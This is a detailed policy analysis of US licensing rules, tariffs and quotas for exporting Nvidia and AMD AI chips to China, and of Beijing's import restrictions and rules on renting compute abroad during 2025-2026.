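Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, a chip can qualify for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD rates the MI325X at 1,307 teraflops at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 20,912.

TPP of the MI325X = 1,307 × 16 ≈ 20,900

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both limits? |
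|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| B30A (proposed) | 30,000 | 4,000 GB/s | No, TPP too high |

AMD's MI325X is less than 0.5% below the TPP limit and about 8% below the bandwidth limit, while the H200 is about a quarter below both. BIS therefore seems to have set the limits to fit the MI325X, even though the H200 was the chip Trump had announced.

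The ceiling is far above the limits at which a chip first needs a licence. A maker has some hope of getting a licence for a chip that falls between those limits and the ceiling.

### Which exports qualify

Case-by-case review applies to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for transfers inside China. A Chinese company that receives H200s under licence therefore needs a further licence to pass them on to another Chinese company, which BIS would normally refuse.

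The presumption of denial also still applies to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. Alibaba can hope for a licence to use H200s in Hangzhou but not in Singapore. Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) pointed out that a company's ownership can be enough to rule out case-by-case review. BIS did not explain why it is stricter about Singapore than about mainland China. As a result of this rule, licensed chips for Chinese companies have to go through Chinese customs, which lets Beijing block them.

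### What the exporter has to certify

To get case-by-case review, an exporter must meet nine requirements, and BIS says it will routinely check what exporters submit. The hardest requirements concern supply. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay existing or new US orders for any of its advanced chips, so an H200 for China must not hold up a newer Rubin chip for a US buyer. It must also show that the Chinese orders will not take factory capacity that would otherwise produce equally advanced or better chips for users in the United States.

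Taken literally, these conditions are almost impossible to meet for a company that can sell every chip it makes. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that BIS would not approve a single H200 licence if it applied the rule in good faith. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026), which quotes her, notes that BIS did not specify what data would prove that an exporter can supply US customers who have not ordered yet. Representative John Molenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department that the global memory chip shortage could also make the conditions hard to meet. BIS has nevertheless approved hundreds of thousands of chips, so it must be accepting a looser standard of proof than Warren's. Exporters can most easily meet the supply condition with chips already in stock.

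The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no party to the deal is on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign companies. Buyers must not give such parties remote access to the chips either. The rule uses BIS's own definition of a military user and does not mention the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese companies with alleged military ties. BIS could therefore license sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which are on the Pentagon's list.

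The Chinese buyer has to describe how it screens its customers and how it guards the building. If it rents out computing power, the exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Because China is included, a Chinese cloud company would have to name nearly everyone who will rent the chips, and it may not want to give those names to a US supplier. Mortlock and colleagues expect some of the required information to be difficult to obtain.

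If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to any user that the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS authorises it. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing a model that it had trained on licensed H200s. It is hard to see how BIS would find out which chips Alibaba had used.

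The laboratory that tests each shipment must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale apart from its fee. It confirms that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter stated. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they name another. Mortlock and colleagues describe outside testing as fairly new in US export licensing and take it as a sign that BIS was no longer satisfied with exporters' own statements.

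### The 50% cap

The quota matters most to a chip designer. For each product, the exporter has to show that the computing power it sends to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. US shipments count from when the product first went on sale to US customers until the date of the licence application.

Chips allowed = 50% × (US chips × TPP per chip) ÷ TPP per chip

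If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to US customers, their aggregate TPP would be about 15.8 billion. Half of that is 7.9 billion, so Nvidia could send China 500,000 H200s. TPP cancels out when the comparison is between shipments of the same chip, so BIS could have counted chips instead, as it does in its introduction to the rule.

The cap is half of a chip's US shipments, so a chip sold only in China has an allowance of zero. Without a valid certification under the cap, BIS reviews the application under the presumption of denial. The H20 is well below both limits, but because Nvidia made it mainly for China, its allowance is probably close to zero, and a new application for it would be in a worse position than one for the much stronger H200. Tom's Hardware also concluded, in *Trump introduces 25% tariff on export of chips*, that the rule implicitly prevents makers from designing cut-down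 chips to get past the restrictions, and gave AMD's MI308 as an example. Licences that BIS granted in 2025 seem to have remained valid, since AMD still expected MI308 sales in early 2026.

Law firms summarise the cap differently. Covington (2026) describes it as half of the US shipments of the "identical" chips, and Pillsbury as half of the US shipments of "the product". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) and Mondaq (2026) do not say that the chips sold to China and the chips counted in the United States must be the same. If they can be different, a maker with 1 million H200s in the United States could send China about 3.3 million chips with the TPP of an H20 (half the H200s' total TPP, or 7.9 billion, ÷ 2,368).

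The text of the rule supports Covington's reading. BIS identifies the product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, and compares exports with US shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities". ArentFox Schiff and Mondaq were probably abbreviating.

It is less clear how much a maker can change a product before it counts as a new one. The exporter has to explain any changes to the model's specifications since its launch, so BIS seems to expect some. But a China version of the H200 with slower links would differ in one of the five figures that define the product, so Nvidia would probably have to start counting that version's US sales from zero.

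A maker might get around the cap by designing a chip just under the ceiling and selling it in the United States first, which would allow one sale in China for every two US sales. None of the nine certifications rules this out, but the summary at the head of the rule does, because it covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. Mortlock and colleagues therefore read the rule as limited to chips on sale on 13 January 2026, while Covington and Pillsbury mention availability without a cut-off date. The text of a regulation normally carries more weight than its summary, but BIS can refuse any application it reviews case by case. The maker would also have to find US customers for a chip weaker than the Blackwell and Rubin chips they can already buy.

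This route therefore favours companies that have already sold an old chip widely at home. A company designing a new product for China has to stay below the limits that trigger a licence requirement, as Nvidia did with its workstation cards. A China-only design between those limits and the ceiling benefits very little from the rule.

The allowance for an old chip also stops growing when US customers stop buying it, so the H200's allowance is probably close to its final size. BIS would have to raise the performance ceiling before Blackwell chips could be sold under the same kind of licence.

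### The payment to the US government

The 15% of revenue that the US government asked for in August 2025 covered AMD's MI308 as well as the H20. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, according to VectorShift's summary of its results. At 15%, the sums were small, about $9 million on the roughly $60 million that Nvidia earned from licensed H20s and about $59 million on AMD's $390 million of MI308 sales in late 2025.

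The payment drew immediate legal objections. Article I of the US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, called the payment an export tax in effect, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged it probably unconstitutional. heise online's *AI Chips for China* notes that the Supreme Court has read the clause as forbidding taxes that directly burden the export process. The Court has allowed fees that pay for a service to the exporter, but 15% of revenue bears no relation to the cost of processing a licence. The Export Control Reform Act is a separate obstacle because it prohibits fees for licence applications.

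Clark Packard, a trade specialist at the Cato Institute, suggested a possible defence of the charge in Reason's *Trump Administration Plans to Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025), which is that the Export Clause limits Congress, whereas the president imposed this charge. Packard added that a president who imposes taxes himself raises a more basic problem about the separation of powers. The defence is weak because a president can tax only with authority from Congress, and Congress cannot hand over a power that the Constitution denies it. The government could also argue that the companies agreed to pay, though they did so to obtain licences that only the government could grant.

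For the H200, the administration replaced the informal agreement with a tariff. On 14 January 2026, the day after BIS announced its rule, Trump signed the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The H200 has to pass through the United States for testing on its way from Taiwan, so the importer owes 25% of its value. ArentFox Schiff suggested that this may let the government collect its share without breaking the ban on licence fees.

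Several details suggest that the tariff is meant for chips on their way to China. It covers a narrow range around the H200 and another around the MI325X (a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second). Chips for US data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies and most other domestic uses are exempt. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation prohibits this. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* describes the proclamation as implementing the 25% fee that Trump had announced.

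Because the tariff ranges are narrow, a chip with a TPP of 19,000 would fall between them while staying below the ceiling for case-by-case review, so its importer would owe no tariff until the president amended the proclamation. Pillsbury also notes that companies can already import goods duty-free for testing if they post a bond and re-export the goods within a set time. US customs might not accept this for the H200, since it would defeat the purpose of the tariff.

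Fritz (2026), writing for the monitoring group Global Trade Alert, argues that the licence, the compulsory US testing and the import duty together amount to an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Section 232 does not authorise the duty either, because it lets the president adjust imports, whereas this duty raises revenue from chips that will be re-exported.

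The tariff is still easier to defend than the 15% payment. It is formally a duty on imports, which the clause on exports does not cover, and Congress did delegate power over imports to the president. The compulsory stop in the United States weakens this defence. A court that looked at how the duty works in practice would see that the exporter cannot avoid it by shipping from Taiwan or reclaim it when the chips leave the United States. The stop also makes the chips literally exports from a US state.

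No court has settled whether the H200 payment is legal. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency-powers law, but Lawfare noted that the decision did not directly address his powers under other statutes. The companies that pay the duty have the clearest grounds to sue, but they depend on the same administration for their licences. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, senior Democrats on Congress's tax-writing committees, called the payment "an unconstitutional export tax" in a letter of 12 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump's commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*.

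The tariff takes a large part of a chip maker's profit. If a chip costs half its price to make, a 25% tariff on the full price takes half the profit. But the maker has no new design costs, and it can sell leftover chips to customers elsewhere if the rules change.

### Licences and sales

BIS does not normally publish its licensing decisions for individual companies, but Representative Brian Mast used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release those for Nvidia's and AMD's chips on 19 November 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about 26%.

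Under the 50% cap, the makers would have needed to sell at least 6.8 million of the same chips in the US to ship all 3.4 million requested.

*Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists some of the approvals. Nvidia could send 75,000 H200s each to Alibaba and Tencent and a similar number to ByteDance. AMD could send similar quantities of its own chip to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 to the ride-hailing company Didi, which could also buy 24,780 chips from Nvidia. BIS seems to have allowed each supplier up to 75,000 chips per customer, since that figure recurs. AMD's three approvals total about 225,000 chips, and under the cap it could ship all of them only if US customers had received at least 450,000 of the same model. Outsiders cannot check this because AMD does not publish unit sales by model.

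If all the approved chips were H200s, their aggregate TPP would be 13.9 billion, equal to that of about 5.9 million H20s. Their memory bandwidth would equal that of only about 1.1 million H20s, fewer than the 1.3 million that Chinese companies were waiting for in April 2025. The licences therefore offered Chinese companies much more capacity for training than the H20 had, but not much more for generating answers.

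Approvals for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the car maker BYD covered 272,000 chips, 31% of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who called the share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The department replied that its licensing follows the January rule, which added security requirements. Mast's committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to sell through intermediaries that might be fronts for smuggling. Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

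By May 2026 Nvidia had delivered none of the licensed H200s. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the House committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reported in late August that the shipments accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue of $89 billion.

Sales of licensed Hopper chips then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, still only 2.2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, that would be about 96,000 H200s, or 11% of the chips that BIS had approved for the two makers. It would be far fewer than the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported waiting in Hong Kong, so either that count is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sold. If the import value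 equalled the sale price, the US government would have collected about $600 million in duty on the quarter's sales.

Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, and it left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. The halt was new, but the omission by itself means little, because Nvidia had also left China out of its previous forecast and then sold $2.4 billion there.

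Nvidia gave no reason for the halt. The announcement came a day after BIS tightened its rules on remote access and five days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, and the company also announced a new board committee on national security and export controls at the time, according to The Straits Times. Chinese restrictions on imports could also explain the halt.

A BIS licence normally lasts four years, so the company could probably resume shipments without applying again, unless BIS revokes Nvidia's licences. Nvidia's announcement did not affect AMD's separate approvals for the MI325X.

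## Whether Beijing lets the chips in

A US licence allows Nvidia to send an H200 to China, but the Chinese government decides whether the chip can enter the mainland. Since mid-2025 Chinese officials have acted against the H20, then the RTX 6000D, then the H200. They have published no rule for any of these products, so a chip maker cannot look up what China will accept.

### Who decides in China

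Four authorities are involved. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and data security, and can summon suppliers to answer questions about their products. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the chip industry. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, must approve each H200 purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The customs administration enforces these authorities' decisions at the border.

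Chinese officials usually give their instructions to the buyers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that in December 2025 planning and industry officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many H200s they would need and for what. A supplier that isn't at such a meeting has to learn the terms from its customers. The US government also didn't publish its April 2025 letter ending licence-free sales of the H20, but it did send the letter to Nvidia. Informal guidance lets an undecided government change the terms, or treat two companies differently, without announcing anything.

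### From discouragement to rationing

China's action against the H20 began on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised to license the chip again. The Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors", hidden ways for outsiders to get into the chip or control it (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Officials then pressed companies not to buy the H20, and The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted* dates an effective block to around August. This is a large part of why Nvidia earned only about $60 million from its H20 licences.

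In September the regulators told companies to cancel their RTX 6000D orders, according to The Decoder, which cited the Financial Times. The Financial Times also reported that the regulators had asked Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers how their chips compared with the Nvidia products that US rules allowed, and had concluded that the Chinese chips were as good or better.

Nvidia nevertheless prepared to sell the H200. In December 2025 it told Chinese customers that it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 of the chips from stock before the Lunar New Year in mid-February, according to The Tech Portal's *Nvidia gears up to resume AI chip sales to China from 2026* (2025). Chinese companies had already ordered more than 2 million at about $27,000 each, or $54 billion, and Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

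On 13 January 2026, the day BIS announced its licensing rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary. That same week, customs authorities told customs agents that the chip was not allowed into China. One of Reuters' sources called the wording "basically a ban for now", though officials were discussing exemptions for universities and research. Within days, some makers of H200 parts had paused production, according to *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026).

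Reports over the next months conflicted. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) mentions a January agreement to import several hundred thousand H200s. In March Reuters reported that Nvidia had won Beijing's approval, and Jensen Huang told CNBC much the same, but officials then withheld the approval (The Standard's *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*). By May Huang was telling investors to "expect nothing".

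In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could soon buy some H200s, on more definite terms than before. Asianet Newsable's *China Could Reportedly Let BABA, ByteDance, DeepSeek Buy NVDA H200 Chips*, relaying The Information, reports that companies could use the chips only for training and only on public data, not on sensitive customer data. For inference, Beijing wanted them to give priority to Chinese processors. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that each buyer also had to explain why a locally made chip would not do. The total under consideration was fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what the companies had requested earlier in the year.

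ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200 chips in August. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that Beijing wanted each company to keep most of its US allowance of up to 100,000 chips off the mainland, and was directing buyers to Hong Kong. Neither company has a data centre there, according to Digital Trends' *NVIDIA delivers 10,000 H200 chips to Chinese ByteDance and Tencent*.

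By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, CNA). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each by then, and intermediaries had brought in small quantities by indirect routes.

| Quantity | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies' H200 orders, December 2025 | More than 2 million |
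| US approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips, December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 879,000 |
| Total that Beijing was considering for the H200, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s that several large companies had each received | About 10,000 |

Beijing was considering letting in less than a quarter as many chips as Washington had approved, though the comparison is rough because the US figure includes AMD's chips.

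The deliveries are small but useful. A company with 10,000 H200s has almost five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and better ones. The deliveries are also consistent with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia had $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to 25 October, which at $27,000 per chip is about 89,000 chips, enough for eight companies to receive 10,000 each.

The stock in Hong Kong is worth about $16 billion at the same price. If all of it came through the United States, as the licensing rule requires, importers may already have owed about $4 billion in tariffs on chips that nobody is using. Hong Kong cannot power them, according to Tom's Hardware. By IFP's server figures, 600,000 H200s need about 770 megawatts.

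The hold-up is a likely reason for Nvidia's unexplained decision in November to stop shipping. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). It is unclear whether the halt also covers the chips already in Hong Kong. If it doesn't, Beijing could still let them in without any new shipment.

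### Why Beijing holds back

The Business Times' sources said officials gave no reasons for the January instructions, so most accounts of Beijing's motives are inferences from the conditions it set.

Chinese officials publicly raised the risk of hidden access when they summoned Nvidia over the H20. Nobody has shown that the chip contains a backdoor, but some members of the US Congress want exported chips to report their location, and a Chinese regulator could reasonably ask what else such a chip might transmit. The limits on the H200's use are consistent with this concern, because training on public data exposes little, whereas inference processes what users type.

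The concern about dependence is easier to document. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to license it again in July. Nvidia started shipping licensed H200s in mid-2026 and stopped in November. A Chinese company that had planned its data centres around either chip would have had to redo its plans. Software adds to the dependence, because programs written for Nvidia's chips take work to move to others. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on CNBC in July 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to get addicted to American technology. The main argument in Washington for selling the chips is that they create this dependence, which is also a good reason for Beijing to refuse them.

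Some of Beijing's conditions make sense as protection for Chinese chip makers but not as security measures. A government worried only about backdoors would not need buyers to show that local chips were inadequate. In December 2025 officials also considered requiring buyers to purchase a set ratio of domestic processors with each Nvidia order, according to The Tech Portal. That would guarantee orders for Huawei and Cambricon without improving security.

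The weak point of this policy is that Chinese AI chips are already in short supply. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 takes no sale from it today, and blocking the H200 leaves Chinese AI companies with less computing power without raising Huawei's output. The case for a block therefore depends on later benefits. Companies that have to use Chinese chips now will find the chips' faults, write software for them, and still be customers when supply improves. The July easing looks like an attempt to get more computing power now while keeping some of those benefits. Analysts quoted by Feng called it a "middle-ground solution" that eases a shortage of training chips while domestic makers catch up.

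Reuters reported in January that it was unclear whether Beijing might also use the restrictions as a bargaining tactic in talks with Washington. There is no public evidence that Beijing has offered to lift them in exchange for anything.

### What the companies would buy

At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200 chips was priced at more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China. CNA reported that this was about three times the price a year earlier. Eight H200s cost $216,000 at Nvidia's order price, so the server was priced at more than four times the official price of its chips, although it also contains processors, memory and network adapters.

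An H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China in October 2025, when the US still barred sales of the chip there. Two months later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it, and by the next October the price had tripled. These figures come from one person, and the worldwide shortage of AI chips and memory must account for part of the increase. But US permission did not bring in enough chips to push the price down.

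Servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington has never licensed for China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan each, and some have reached Chinese data centres. Filings that Bloomberg reviewed show a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a site in Shanghai. The rack's owner had used it as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan (The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*). A second company at the site described a Blackwell server when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. The firm financed this company, which held smuggled chips, while planning officials in Beijing were rationing a legal Nvidia chip.

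The large internet companies also tried to influence the terms of the legal trade. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told a congressional committee that Nvidia had asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the licence conditions the Commerce Department was proposing in early 2026, and that both had sent back edits (Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026)). They probably would not have done so unless they expected to buy.

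### The Chinese alternatives

Huawei leads the domestic market with its Ascend line. Its best chip at the end of 2025 was the Ascend 910C. IFP's comparison of the 910C with the H200 gives a rough idea of its specifications.

TPP of the 910C = 15,832 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 12,000

Memory bandwidth of the 910C = 4,800 ÷ 1.5 = 3,200 gigabytes per second

These figures support the regulators' conclusion of September 2025 about the RTX 6000D, which has less than half of the 910C's memory bandwidth and probably less than half of its computing power. They only partly support it for the H20. The 910C has five times the H20's TPP, but the H20's memory is 25% faster, so the H20 could still generate answers faster for a single user. The figures also leave out software, where Nvidia's advantage is largest.

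Huawei announced the next generation, the Ascend 950, in September 2025 and scheduled two versions for 2026. Both were to do 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, a TPP of 8,000, a third less than the 910C's. One version, with memory bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second, is meant for reading prompts, and the other, with 4,000, is meant for generating answers and for training. Huawei evidently agreed with the designers who give each phase of inference its own chips.

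The number of chips Huawei can make matters at least as much as their speed. James puts its 2026 output at about 750,000 chips, but the figure comes from an unconfirmed leaked transcript. If all of them were 910Cs, their aggregate TPP would be about 9 billion, compared with about 9.5 billion for the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. On these numbers, the H200s that Beijing was keeping out in November have more computing power than all the chips Huawei would make in 2026. The gap would be wider if many of Huawei's chips were Ascend 950s.

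Cambricon, a Beijing company that makes Siyuan accelerators, is much smaller. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was about 2.9 billion yuan ($400 million), more than forty times that of a year earlier but less than a tenth of what Nvidia earned from the H20 in about ten weeks of the same period. Chinese regulators named Cambricon's chips alongside Huawei's as purchases that might count towards a quota.

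Several internet companies design their own chips, which they can use without either government's permission. Alibaba said on 19 November 2026 that it was training the next generation of its Qwen models on chips it had developed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly working with Huawei to pretrain its next model, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. If both succeed, there will be less reason to import H200s for training. However, Alibaba has only announced that training is under way, and DeepSeek's earlier attempt on Huawei's chips failed.

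Shortages of chipmaking equipment and HBM hold back all of these designers. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print fine circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. They have to make the same patterns through repeated exposures on older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Chinese chip makers are still struggling to get advanced manufacturing equipment. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the world's HBM, and US rules restrict its sale to China. Each 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so 750,000 chips would need 6 million stacks. Huawei said that the Ascend 950 would use HBM of its own design, but a manufacturer in China still has to produce it in quantity.

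Market shares are harder to measure. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95% to zero. It did not stay there, given the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales in a single quarter, and such figures leave out smuggled and rented chips. Huang also describes Huawei as "very, very strong" and says that US controls gave it the market. He may be right, but he has reason to stress this because it is his main argument for loosening the controls. The shortage of Chinese chips and the price of an H200 server suggest that Huawei has taken over Nvidia's customers faster than it can supply them.

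### Too weak for Beijing or too strong for Washington

The two governments' preferences leave a chip maker very little to sell. The US rules for licence-free sales limit computing power far more than usefulness for inference, so the chips that Nvidia can sell without a licence, or once could, are mainly inference chips. Beijing wants Chinese processors to do inference. It will make an exception for foreign chips used in training, but a chip good enough for training needs a US licence.

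| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5500 | Under 4,800 | 1,398 GB/s | No licence needed | May not allow bulk purchases |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Licence needed since April 2025 | Discouraged since August 2025 |
| Ascend 910C | About 12,000 | About 3,200 GB/s | Not a US product | Preferred |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Licence, with a quota | Rationed, for training only |
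| B30A (proposed) | 30,000 | 4,000 GB/s | Never agreed | No decision needed |

A foreign chip that both governments might accept has to be clearly better than the 910C and still below the US ceiling for case-by-case review. Its TPP has to be between about 12,000 and 21,000, and its memory bandwidth between 3,200 and 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are in this range, which probably explains why they are the only two data-centre chips with much of a market left.

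The range will shrink if Huawei improves and Washington leaves the ceiling unchanged. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027, with a TPP of about 16,000 and memory bandwidth of 9,600 gigabytes per second. If it arrives on time and in quantity, which is a lot to assume, it will match the H200's computing power and exceed the memory bandwidth that the US rule allows. Beijing would then have little reason to admit the H200.

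While chips are scarce, however, a company that cannot get enough 910Cs will take something weaker, as the orders for millions of RTX PRO 5500 cards show. That card is also the next test of Beijing's policy. Its specifications are worse than the 910C's for almost any data-centre job, and regulators told companies to cancel orders for its near-twin in 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that they may not approve bulk purchases this time either. A chip maker planning its 2027 production therefore has to guess how short of computing power Chinese officials think their own companies are.

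### Beijing's response to the November rule

China reacted to the US rule on remote access within a day. On 17 November the Commerce Ministry said that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The Foreign Ministry called it economic coercion. Neither ministry said what the countermeasures would be.

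Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen two days later. Neither government has announced any decision on chips from the meeting, and the licence terms for the H200, the ban on Blackwell and Beijing's import limits did not change. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the talks, though Trump spoke of Blackwell sales in two or three years. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on artificial intelligence and a plan for stable relations. Xi's only apparent reference to the new rule was a remark about managing disagreements that the two sides could not resolve at once.

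Refusing Nvidia's chips would be a poor way for China to retaliate. Nvidia was no longer counting on licensed sales there, and Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told analysts that the November rule would not affect total revenue because the backlog of orders for newer chips was so large. Minerals give China much more leverage. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which chip makers and defence companies use, and in December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to an earlier round of chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

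The Commerce Ministry extended that suspension on 24 November 2026, a day after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. Beijing could have retaliated by letting it expire as scheduled on 27 November. A separate ban on exports to US military users stayed in force (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives several explanations for this restraint. Xi wants calm relations with Washington before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. Beijing also sees the US agencies as divided and is waiting to see how strictly they enforce the rule. Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University in Shanghai, said China was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

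The extension is short. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the suspension of the minerals ban ends on 27 January. Foreign data centres that serve Chinese AI companies have 90 days from mid-November to obtain US licences, so Beijing will have to decide on the truce and the suspension before that period ends in mid-February.

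## Renting computing power from outside China

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia does not need Beijing's permission to import them. It sends its code and data to an operator there, then trains a model or runs a chatbot on the operator's machines. The chip maker does not have to design a special version for China and can sell its newest products, which Washington has never licensed for China.

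### Evidence of the scale

Operators rarely name their tenants, so outsiders have to judge the size of this business from individual deals. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres, and that the practice had grown since Washington stopped licence-free sales of the H20. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips, which the Shanghai company INF Tech was to use. At 36,000 TPP each, the figure National Law Review gives for Nvidia's B200, those chips have a combined TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the limit BIS set a year later.

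In early November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. This suggests that Chinese customers often rented a substantial share of the capacity.

### The 12 million limit

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers exports of advanced chips to data centres, and transfers of chips already abroad. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, and the rule applies wherever the data centre is. Country Group D:5 includes China, Russia, Iran and Cambodia.

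The limit equals about 758 H200s but far fewer B300s, Nvidia's best Blackwell chips.

Number of B300s = 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

This calculation uses the B300's peak of 15 petaflops at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 60,000. National Law Review uses 54,000 for the same chip, probably because Nvidia rates some versions lower, and arrives at 223 chips. An operator with three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would be under the limit at 54,000 per chip (11.7 million in total) but over it at 60,000 (almost 13 million).

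| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 to 60,000 | 201 to 223 |

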